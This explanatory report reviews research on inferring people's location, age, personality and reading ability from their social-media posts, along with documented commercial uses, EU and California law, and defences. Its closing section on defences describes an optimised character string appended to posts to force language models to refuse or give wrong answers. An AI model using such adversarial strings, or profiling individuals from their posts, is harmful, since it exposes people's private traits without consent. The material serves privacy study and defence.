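*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common, using a single phrase that a reader could point to.

In Smirnov's model, a single word is almost no evidence about a student, because many weak readers mention books and many strong readers mention cars. The model adds up slight tendencies over hundreds of words.

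A specific clue can be much stronger evidence than a small difference in word frequency. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a writer belongs to a group by how much more common that evidence is in the group than outside it. If people in Melbourne are 1,000 times as likely as others to mention hook turns, one mention multiplies the odds that the writer lives there by 1,000. If a word is 5% more common among strong readers, one use multiplies the odds by 1.05, and it takes about 142 such words to multiply them by 1,000. In practice it takes more, because words that occur together partly repeat the same evidence.

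A model that averages word vectors can hardly use a clue that appears in only one post. Suppose one of a student's 50 posts mentions a prize in a national literature competition. Even if the model scored that post 100 points above the others, the student's average would rise by only 2 points. A large language model can base its whole answer on that post.

Inferences from clues should also transfer across platforms better than statistical associations do. Mentioning a hook turn suggests that the writer is in Melbourne on both Reddit and X, whereas the link between mentioning Nabokov and reading scores depends on who mentions him on each site.

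### Labels that annotators read off the text

Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to 2016. To establish the true attributes, the researchers read each profile and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, income and location. They could see which forums the comments came from and could search the web for hard cases, while the models saw only the comments.

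GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. Bigger models were more accurate, with the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 at 51% and the largest at 66%. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling, and they estimate that the models did the work about 240 times faster and 100 times more cheaply.

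These results, from 2023 models, measure how well a language model recovers what a person can find in the text. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, but the researchers were reasonably certain of only 1,066. GPT-4 gave about 911 answers known to be right, or 22% of the possible total. The correct values of the other labels are unknown. The profiles also came from forums chosen because people were likely to reveal personal details there. Such a benchmark could include a student's PISA score only if the student had announced it or left an obvious hint.

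A 2026 evaluation has the same kind of label. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, asked four language models to infer the occupation and main interest of 383 verified Twitter users from 50 tweets each. Two of the researchers had assigned the true categories by reading the users' profile descriptions and tweets, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows the share of correct answers for the language models and for three of the trained models used for comparison:

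| Model | Interest (25 categories) | Occupation (18 categories) | Occupation (38 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 76% | 78% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 69% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 72% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2, prompted | 31% | 36% | 3% |
| BART, fine-tuned | 47% | 70% | 51% |
| TF-IDF word counts, trained | 42% | 56% | 32% |
| Word2Vec embeddings, trained | 3% | 22% | 13% |

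BART, a language model from 2019, learned from only a fifth of the labelled data and did about as well as GPT-4o on the broader occupations. Most of the trained models' percentages match whole numbers out of 77 (54 out of 77 is 70.13%), which suggests that Davoudi and colleagues tested them on only a fifth of the users. The margin of error would then be about 10 points, too wide to rank BART against GPT-4o.

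The word-embedding model was right 3% of the time, and random guessing among 25 categories would be right 4% of the time, so the result is too poor to be informative. A few hundred users are probably too few for that many categories, or something went wrong in training.

The tweets sometimes nearly state the answer. One user had written about being a certified emergency manager, and Gemini correctly chose protective services, while DeepSeek chose firefighting and GPT-4o chose social work. The models may also have recognised some of the users, since all of them had verified accounts and more than 500 followers. Davoudi and colleagues checked for this in a separate task, recognising who wrote a tweet, by using tweets written after the models' training, but the tweets for occupations and interests were older.

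### Answers written in by design

*What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids uncertain labels by using fictional users. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote profiles for 50 people, each with 28 private attributes, then planned which attributes would leak and in which posts. The resulting benchmark, SopriBench, has 500 posts with 1,569 images and 781 leaked attributes. Only 8% of the leaked attributes are stated outright, and 63% can be inferred only by combining several posts. For example, a delivery screenshot, a favourite snack shop and a train station might together show where somebody lives.

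Peng and colleagues also score how specific and how sensitive each correct answer is. Their privacy exposure score is

PES = Σ(g × s) / Σs

where g runs from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a fully specific one, and s is the sensitivity of the attribute, from 1 to 5. Suppose a system gets a person's favourite sport exactly right (g = 1, s = 1) but finds only the city they live in, not the address (g = 0.4, s = 5). Both answers are correct, but the score is (1 + 2) / 6 = 0.5.

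The Argus system keeps a list of guesses about each attribute and looks for evidence for or against them in other posts, images and web searches. A guess with enough support becomes evidence for further guesses. Argus scored 0.55, against 0.44 for the best other system. Its lead was largest, at 0.17, for attributes that required several posts to infer. When the researchers removed the step that checks evidence, Argus got more attributes at least roughly right, but its exposure score fell.

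Combining clues in this way differs from averaging tendencies, because each clue rules out some possibilities and a person can check every step. The benchmark can't test for tendencies because its users are invented. If strong and weak readers use common words slightly differently in real life, the invented users will show that difference only if Gemini happens to reproduce it.

### Labels that people supplied themselves

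Reddit users sometimes display their age, sex or personality type next to their name. PANDORA, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* describes as a collection of about 17 million Reddit comments, uses these statements as labels. The labels are independent of the comments a person writes, but people can lie, and those who display a personality type may be unusual.

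Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, used GPT-4o to infer the age and sex of 208 PANDORA users, who had written about 450 comments each on average. They first removed comments that directly revealed the answer. With Staab and colleagues' approach, which puts all of a user's comments into one prompt, GPT-4o was right 92.1% of the time, but seven users had written too much to fit. A second system, AutoProfiler, finished only 144 users and was 57.0% accurate when failures were counted as errors. GraphProfiler, which turns the comments into a network of linked facts and then prompts the model about each attribute, covered all 208 users and was 84.6% accurate.

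GraphProfiler also cites the comments behind each answer, a median of 2.6% of a user's comments for age and 3.1% for sex. Given only the cited comments, GPT-4o was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random comments. Guessing everyone's sex at random would give about 25% across the two attributes, so with random comments GPT-4o must often have given no usable answer. A model that depends on clues would behave this way. But 51.9% is below the 84.6%, so the rest of a user's history also contributed, through either further clues or tendencies.

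For sex, the best of these results is not a clear advance. GPT-4o reached 93.8% with all comments in one prompt, slightly above the 91.9% of Schwartz and colleagues' 2013 Facebook model, but the two were tested on different people and platforms.

Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, tested how well small trained models can infer personal attributes from single PANDORA comments. They converted more than a million comments into vectors with MiniLM, a small embedding model, and trained logistic regressions and decision trees on them. The improvement in F1 over always guessing the most common group was 0.25 for sex, 0.25 for being from the United States, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for the four personality dimensions.

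These improvements look larger than they are. When two groups are equally big, always guessing the same one gives an average F1 of 0.33, and guessing at random gives 0.50. So an improvement of 0.25 means an F1 of about 0.58, and an improvement of 0.20 means about 0.53, barely better than random. Agarwalla and Sayer balanced the groups where they could, so this probably applies to many of their tests. They had also selected the most promising combinations of forum and trait beforehand, and they don't mention keeping each author's comments together when splitting the data. Both could inflate the results.

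The weak results partly reflect the task, since a single comment, like a single VK post, contains little information.

In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 only the usernames of 1,384 X users, and the models looked up the accounts themselves. The researchers compared the models' answers with the age, gender, class and politics that the users had reported in a 2018 survey. Survey answers are better labels than profile tags. Accuracy was above 50% for every attribute except politics with o3, and Alizadeh and colleagues describe the results as well above chance.

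Chance is a low baseline for these predictions. One of the four age groups, "adult", ran from 25 to 64, and the median participant was 33, so always answering "adult" would probably be right for most people. Alizadeh and colleagues also merged the three middle answers for class and for politics into one category each, which makes "middle class" and "moderate" safe guesses. For test accounts that they had created and X had suspended, the models had only a name and a picture to use, yet their accuracy for gender and politics was not significantly different from their accuracy on accounts that were not suspended. Some of the models' success may therefore come from names and photographs rather than from what people wrote.

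### Personality scores

Peters and Matz found that the prompted models' estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average (0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4). Earlier models trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.37, according to the preprint. The prompted models therefore explained about 8% of the variation in scores, compared with about 14% for the earlier models. Peters and Matz described the prompted models as slightly less accurate in the preprint, but described the accuracy as similar in the abstract of the published version.

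Errors were smaller for women than for men on several traits. GPT-3.5 also made smaller errors for younger people on openness and conscientiousness, but GPT-4's errors did not differ by age. The models ranked men about as accurately as women, so the gender difference in errors came from the overall level of the scores. GPT-4 rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, although the questionnaires showed no significant difference in these traits. Its ratings also failed to show that women reported more neuroticism. Using GPT-4's ratings to compare men and women would therefore give the wrong answer for most traits.

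Peters and Matz expected better results on newer posts, because the posts they used dated from 2007 to 2012 and online language has changed. Results were no better on the Italian posts that Marengo and colleagues used, which dated from the two years before mid-2018, even with the newer models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Marengo and colleagues' questionnaire had only two questions per trait, which lowers any correlation.

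Marengo and colleagues also found that the two models' ratings matched each other far more closely than they matched users' self-reports. For extraversion, the ratings correlated at 0.83 with each other but only at 0.27 with self-reports. Two language models trained on much the same internet text may associate the same features of a Facebook page with extraversion, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

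### Prompting, embeddings and fine-tuning on one panel

The most direct comparison of methods uses interviews instead of social-media posts. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, had transcripts from 518 American adults, about 3,000 words each, and scores from a ten-question Big Five questionnaire. They prompted GPT-5 mini, fitted a ridge regression to ready-made embeddings, and fine-tuned several models. The trained methods learned from 414 people, and the researchers tested them on the remaining fifth. These are correlations with the questionnaire scores:

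| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| OpenAI's large embedding, ridge regression | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (run 1) | −0.09 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
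| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (run 2) | −0.14 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Prompting barely worked. Asking GPT-5 mini to reason step by step before giving its ratings raised the average only to 0.02. The embedding regression, which uses Smirnov's design with a newer encoder, did nearly as well as the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, and with about 104 people in the test, the difference is well within sampling error. These figures are also unstable: two training runs with identical settings gave 0.39 and 0.17 for extraversion.

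The correlations for conscientiousness and agreeableness are suspiciously high. Zhu and colleagues estimated the reliability of the conscientiousness questions at 0.69, so even a perfect measure of the trait would correlate with the score at about 0.83. The fine-tuned model's correlation was 0.72.

One possible explanation is that the 518 people came from five studies, each with its own interview questions, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injuries or trauma, students and community members. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a trained model could recognise a firefighter from talk about fires and predict the firefighters' average. The prompted model could not know those averages. This would also explain why the embedding regression, using a smaller OpenAI embedding, did no better with more training data, since five group averages are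 easy to learn. Its average correlation was 0.31 with 82 training people and 0.27 with 414. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that they should have tuned the regression's penalty for each sample size. Their main results are for the pooled sample, so it isn't clear how well any method works within one group.

The closest comparison on social-media text also favors trained predictors. Maharjan and colleagues found that embeddings with a small trained network clearly outperformed zero-shot prompting on PANDORA. But the network had probably trained on other posts by the people it was tested on, so some of its lead over the prompted model may come from that overlap.

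Despite these doubts, no study here shows prompting beating a good trained model at predicting questionnaire scores from the same people's text. Training on labels plausibly helps because a questionnaire records how people answer particular questions about themselves, and a general-purpose model has to infer how those answers relate to their writing.

### What nobody has tested

No study seems to have collected posts from several platforms by people with a measured trait and had the same language model infer the trait from each platform's posts. The comparison of developers' LinkedIn and X accounts covered the same people on both sites but had no questionnaire scores for them. Alizadeh and colleagues saw signs in a pilot that their method works beyond X but did not test it systematically. The claim that prompting solves the transfer problem is therefore untested for individuals.

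The same is true of test scores. Wolfram's work comes closest, but it used children's essays rather than social-media posts, and its main outcome was how far the children went in education. Smirnov's panel would allow a clean test. A researcher could give a language model the posts of the 2,468 students, ask it to estimate each student's reading score, and compare the correlation with the embedding model's 0.42.

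The result is hard to predict. Reading skill may show directly in spelling, grammar and the complexity of an argument, which a language model can assess in context, unlike an average of word vectors. But most of the posts are short and have nothing to do with school, and GPT-5 mini failed on much longer interviews, so more text and a newer model do not guarantee a useful answer.

### Where word vectors are still useful

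Scale is one reason to keep a simple model. Smirnov scored 115,804 university users. Peters and Matz's procedure takes 30 language-model requests for a user with 200 posts, so the same job would need up to about 3.5 million requests. Putting all of a user's posts into one prompt would cut this to one request per user, but some histories may be too long for that, as Khan and colleagues found. The embedding model could do the whole job on an ordinary computer.

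At the price Maharjan and colleagues paid for OpenAI embeddings, embedding the 7.6 million posts from the schools and universities in Smirnov's study would cost about $160, although it would take 16 days at the same speed. Most research projects can therefore now afford to use embeddings from a newer model with a small regression, provided they have a labelled panel to fit it.

A fixed list of word scores also gives the same post the same rating every time. When Marengo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same posts ten times, the reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the trait and year. Averaging the ten ratings largely solved this, but cost ten times as much. If a company changes or withdraws a commercial model, a researcher tracking a population over several years can't tell a change in the people from a change in the model.

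The list can also be checked in full. Anyone who suspects that Smirnov's low scores for words about cars and the army penalise men can recalculate every prediction without those words. GraphProfiler's citations show which comments GPT-4o relied on for one person, which is more useful for finding a revealing post. But they don't show how the model would treat everyone else, and a bias there can distort a comparison of schools or universities.

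## What harm can these predictions do, and what limits it?

Smirnov drew a privacy warning from the Twitter result. If nobody discloses a trait on platform A, nobody can train a model there to predict it. But if people disclose the trait on platform B, and users write short texts on both platforms, someone with B's data can train a model on it and run the model on A. Keeping the trait off A then gives its users little protection. Smirnov compared short texts with faces, because people leave traces of both almost everywhere and can't easily avoid it.

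Training labels can come from outside social media, as Smirnov's did from PISA. An employer with staff test results or an insurer with claims records could in principle build a labelled panel the same way, then score people who had never dealt with the company.

### How far does the argument hold?

The models transfer across platforms best when they make predictions about groups. The VK model ranked universities from tweets about as well as from the same users' VK posts. Transfer works moderately well for basic facts about a person, such as gender. A model trained on Facebook posts could infer gender from text messages somewhat better than by guessing.

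The argument is much weaker for individuals when the trait is less visible. On Facebook posts, the topic-based stress model would correctly rank two random people by stress about 60 times in 100. On the same people's tweets, it would do so about 55 times, compared with 50 for guessing. Nobody has checked individual reading scores predicted from tweets. Even on VK, the error for one student is equivalent to several years of schooling.

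These predictions put people at the extremes at greater risk. Among VK students with 20 posts, predictions correlate with scores at 0.54. A student 200 points below average would get a below-average prediction about 90% of the time, compared with about 63% for a student 50 points below.

A large language model can reason from clues about where someone lives, so an attacker doesn't need a second platform or a labelled panel. Peng and colleagues assume an attacker who has only public posts and ordinary tools such as web and map search. Because they used fictional users, their results don't show how often this succeeds against real people.

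### Harm from right guesses and from wrong ones

A correct guess can expose something a person chose to keep private. How much this matters depends on the person. Peng and colleagues give a low sensitivity rating to inferring that someone is heterosexual, and a higher one to inferring that someone belongs to a sexual minority. Companies can also use correct guesses to target people whose weaknesses they can exploit, or to turn away people who would cost them money.

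A wrong guess harms people who don't have the trait. Companies won't necessarily stop using a poor model, because they can profit from predictions that are unreliable for each customer. Suppose an insurer scores 10,000 applicants with a model whose predictions correlate at 0.30 with the trait it cares about, which is typical for personality, and refuses the 1,000 with the worst scores. About 216 of those refused would really be among the worst tenth on the trait, compared with 100 if it refused people at random. But about 290 would be better than the average applicant.

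The insurer benefits overall, but the 290 people it refused are harmed. They may never learn why, and if several insurers buy the same score, all of them will turn away the same people. Errors also differ by race and gender, so some groups would be harmed more than others.

### Documented uses

Most of the known cases involve risk, personality or political views, and none involves predicting test scores. Several projects ended before they reached many people.

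In November 2016, the British car insurer Admiral announced firstcarquote, a scheme for new drivers. With the driver's permission, it would analyse their Facebook posts and Likes for signs of personality traits that Admiral associated with careful driving. Short, concrete sentences and plans to meet at a definite time counted in a driver's favour, and frequent exclamation marks counted against them. The scheme could lower a driver's premium but not raise it. Just before the launch, Facebook refused to allow the analysis, citing its rules against using its data to decide who is eligible for a product, and Admiral went ahead without the posts.

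**Hiring.** In 2018, Predictim, a Californian start-up, offered parents a scan of a babysitter's social-media posts. With the babysitter's consent, its software rated the risk of drug abuse, bullying, and having a "bad attitude" on a scale from 1 to 5. Facebook restricted Predictim's access to user data, and Twitter blocked the company. There seems to be no published test of the ratings' accuracy.

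**Advertising.** The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data, mainly Likes, to estimate American voters' personalities for election campaigns. Nobody has established that its ads changed many votes. In a 2017 field experiment, *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Sandra Matz and three colleagues showed ads to groups of Facebook users whose Likes suggested high or low extraversion or openness. Ads that matched the group's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or general ones. Facebook's delivery system chose who saw each ad, so differences between the audiences may explain part of the gain.

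The lender Lenddo used borrowers' Facebook connections to judge their creditworthiness, including whether their friends had repaid loans. These predictions were based on whom people know, so they are only indirectly relevant to predictions from text.

In 2017, the US immigration agency ICE sought a contractor for an automated system to judge, from social media and other sources, whether visa applicants would contribute positively to society. More than 50 researchers objected that no method could do this reliably, and ICE dropped the machine-learning requirement in 2018. In March 2025, US officials told reporters that the State Department was using AI to review the accounts of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. Officials have published little about how the system works or how often it is wrong.

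Social Sentinel sold American schools and colleges software that scanned public posts for signs of violence or self-harm. In 2022, the *Dallas Morning News* reported that some colleges had also used it to monitor student protests. HSE University suggested using predicted ability to select students or staff, but this is only a possibility so far.

### EU law on inferred data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of certain sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. *What is in a name?*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists these as data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify people, and data about health or sexual orientation. The list does not include reading scores, income or personality.

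The EU Court of Justice extended the ban to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly in case C-184/20, decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required an ethics commission to publish information about officials' private interests, and an official objected, as Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Recognizes Inferred Special Categories* describes. The information could include a partner's name, from which readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation, and the Court held that this was enough for the ban to apply. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the ban also covers data that reveal sensitive facts "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing".

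Estimating depression from tweets fits this description closely. It is less clear how weak a link can be and still count. A partner's name is nearly conclusive evidence of orientation, while any one word is only weak evidence of depression. If every weak association counted, most posts would be sensitive data, and Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* warns that the practical effects could be significant. Wrong predictions can also fall under the ban, because the Court held in a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21) that it applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

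A predicted reading score is still personal data, so whoever produces it needs a legal basis. The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A firm that sells predicted traits therefore can't necessarily avoid responsibility by leaving the final decision to its customer.

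The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting ads through profiling based on sensitive data, and from targeting minors through any profiling. A platform therefore could not target ads at users it inferred to be depressed, but could still target adults it inferred to be extraverted.

### The AI Act and its delays

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring since 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour, or by known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. An insurer that raised car premiums because of Facebook posts might well break this rule. Admiral's scheme would be harder to classify because it offered only discounts.

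Other uses count as "high-risk", which means that they are legal but that providers must manage risks, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes systems for these purposes:

- deciding who gets into a school or university, or evaluating what students have learned
- recruiting people, including targeted job ads and the filtering of applications
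- assessing creditworthiness
- setting prices or assessing risk for life and health insurance
- assessing risks posed by people entering the EU, or helping to examine visa and asylum applications

Car insurance is not on the list, so a scheme like Admiral's would not count as high-risk under it if an insurer ran one in Europe. Most advertising would not count either. Ranking universities for research is also not on the list, as long as nobody uses the results to make decisions about individual students.

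Some systems in the listed areas can avoid the high-risk label if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow task, according to *High-risk AI systems* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. But a system that profiles individuals never qualifies for this exemption, according to *AI Act overview 30.05.2024* (2024), a summary of the law. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person such as their health, finances or performance at work, so it almost always includes estimating a hidden trait from someone's posts.

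These high-risk rules will not apply until 2 December 2027, because an amendment of 8 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them. A system already on the market by then falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, mentions only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

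In the EU today, a company could therefore sell a hiring tool based on applicants' posts without meeting the high-risk requirements, and it might be able to keep selling the same design after 2027. The GDPR and the ban on social scoring would still apply.

### California

California's Consumer Privacy Act has no general ban on inferring sensitive traits, but it counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics. The law lists psychological trends, intelligence, abilities and aptitudes among those characteristics, so a predicted reading score fits this definition better than it fits the EU's list of sensitive data.

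In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that companies must disclose such inferences to people who ask, even if the underlying information came from public sources. Companies don't have to reveal the trade secrets used to make them. The law covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as for revenue or the number of people whose data they hold.

California adopted rules in 2025 for companies that let automated systems make significant decisions, including those about hiring, lending and admission to education. From 1 January 2027, these companies will have to tell people about the system beforehand, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

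Under both approaches, a person has to know or suspect that a company holds a prediction before asking to see it, but a company that scrapes public posts may have no contact with the people it scores.

### Deleting posts

Whether deletion helps depends on how the model works. In Smirnov's averaging model, one post among 50 makes up only 2% of the result. If a student deletes k of n posts, and the deleted posts scored d points below the student's average, the average rises by

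k × d / (n − k)

The earlier estimates imply that a student's posts typically differ from the student's average by about 22 points on the model's raw scale. In a set of 50 posts, the three lowest would then average about 42 points below it. Deleting those three would raise the student's average more than deleting any other three, but only by about 2.7 points (3 × 42 / 47). This is small compared with the standard deviation of about 10 points between the averages of different students with 50 posts each.

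Suppose the student starts in 20th place from the bottom among 100 students:

| Posts deleted out of 50 | Typical change if chosen at random | Change if the lowest-scoring | Place after deleting the lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 points up or down | 1.0 points up | 23rd |
| 3 | 0.8 points up or down | 2.7 points up | 29th |
| 11 | 1.7 points up or down | 8.2 points up | 50th |

To look average, the student would have to delete the right 11 posts, more than a fifth of the total. The student could find them with Smirnov's published word scores, but an insurer's or employer's model would have different, secret scores. Deleting posts at random would barely help, because predictions lose accuracy slowly. By the earlier formula, cutting 50 posts to five lowers the correlation with reading scores from about 0.58 to 0.42.

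Deleting posts works better against language models that rely on a few revealing posts. In a September 2026 experiment, Khan and colleagues took 30 Reddit users whose age or sex GPT-4o had inferred correctly. They deleted the posts that their system had cited as evidence, typically about 3% of a user's history, and ran the inference again. The share of correct answers fell from 100% to 73.3%. When they deleted the same number of random posts instead, it fell to 88.3%.

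The starting success rate was 100% because the researchers had selected only successful inferences. Some of these would probably have failed on a second run with nothing deleted, which may explain why removing a few random posts lowered the rate by almost 12 points. The additional 15-point drop from removing the cited posts is a better measure of what those posts contributed. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 60 inferences, so 15 points would be only nine inferences.

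Nearly three quarters of the inferences survived because other posts contained substitute clues. The same test on invented users gave a similar gap (66.4% against 80.9%). In one example, the system inferred a low income from remarks about budgeting and part-time work. Its answer changed to a medium income when the researchers deleted those remarks, but not when they deleted random ones. Khan and colleagues suggest repeating the process and checking for remaining clues after each round of changes. This only works on posts that nobody has copied yet.

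### Rewriting posts and making a model refuse

Rewriting a post can remove clues to the author's personal attributes while leaving the post online. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines rewriting with a method that makes language models refuse to answer.

To guide the rewriting, a small open model identifies the words it attends to most when guessing the attribute. A second model acts as the attacker and explains step by step how it reached its guess. A language model then rewrites the words and passages involved, and the process repeats up to five times. In one example, a James Bond fan's "a bloke in Montreal" became "a person in a city", and the attacker's guess changed from male to female.

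With GPT-4o as the attacker, the new method reduced accuracy from 71% to 27% on a set of synthetic comments and from 79% to 30% on real Reddit posts. An older rewriting method reduced it to 26% and 41%, respectively, so the new method did better only on the Reddit posts.

Rewriting worked much better for some attributes than others. With a version of Llama 2 as the attacker, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 51% to 41% for income. A place name is easy to replace with "a city", but signs of income are probably spread more widely through a person's writing.

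The refusal method adds a short string of characters to the user's text. A program tries random changes to the string and keeps those that make the model more likely to refuse, for example by starting its answer with "I cannot". Together with rewriting, this reduced accuracy on open models from around 50% to below 5%. If the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, accuracy is still about 14%. For a model that tends to answer anyway, the researchers optimised the string to produce a wrong answer instead. This hides the truth, but the wrong answer could also cause harm, for example if an employer acted on it.

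The defence has several costs:

- **Text quality.** Rewritten text scored about 87 out of 100 for preserved meaning and readability when GPT-4o did the rewriting, and 81 when the weaker GPT-3.5 did it.
- **Access to the model.** The search for a refusal string needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, so Yan and colleagues used it only on open models. GPT-4o and Gemini users got the rewriting alone.
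- **Attackers who clean the text.** When GPT-4o first removed suspicious strings, accuracy without rewriting rose from 2% to 24% for one Llama model and from 0% to 34% for another. Cutting off the last few characters had a large effect on the first model (27%) and almost none on the second (0.8%).
- **Visible clutter.** The researchers judged the loss of meaning from the string with a similarity score of 98%, but people reading the post would still see a strange string of text.

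Yan and colleagues tested only language models. A refusal string would have little effect on Smirnov's model, which has no refusal behavior and would just average in a few more words. Rewriting posts could work, but the user would have to change words in many of them, because rewriting a few would affect the prediction as little as deleting a few.

Private accounts and restrictions on data access protect against both kinds of model by keeping text from outsiders. Facebook blocked Admiral's plan to use drivers' posts, even though the drivers had agreed to it. But platforms can still analyse the posts they hold, and restricting access doesn't recover copies that others have already made.

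### Research and public health

These methods are easiest to justify for groups, where their predictions are also most accurate. Guntuku and colleagues argue that surveying every US county about stress is expensive, but surveying a few hundred volunteers and applying the resulting model to public tweets is cheap. Counties with higher estimated stress also had poorer health and less access to facilities. Such estimates could help a health department decide where to run a proper survey, and a county chosen by mistake would lose little. Publishing the estimates could still harm residents if, for example, insurers used them to set local prices.

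Some health uses depend on identifying individuals. Since 2017, Facebook has used software to find posts that suggest a risk of suicide. Staff review them and sometimes contact the emergency services. Someone in danger may benefit greatly, but a false alarm can send police to the home of someone who is not at risk. Privacy law kept Facebook from introducing the system in the EU.

Smirnov's proposal to measure how much schools help their pupils also concerns groups, so the research team would not need to share any individual pupil's prediction.

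Only some of the people whose posts were analyzed gave consent. Smirnov had permission from 79% of the original student sample, but then applied the model, without asking, to about 155,000 other users, or 44 for every student who had consented. VK's terms warn users that others may see what they publish, and the company confirmed that researchers could use its public data. Someone who knows that strangers can read a birthday greeting may still not expect them to estimate a reading score from it. In the stress study, too, the participants gave informed consent, but the people whose tweets were used for the county estimates did not.

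Sharing a finished model instead of the data behind it protects the panel and lets others check the work. But anyone, including people who would never have been allowed to see the panel's data, can use Smirnov's published model and word scores on a stranger's posts.
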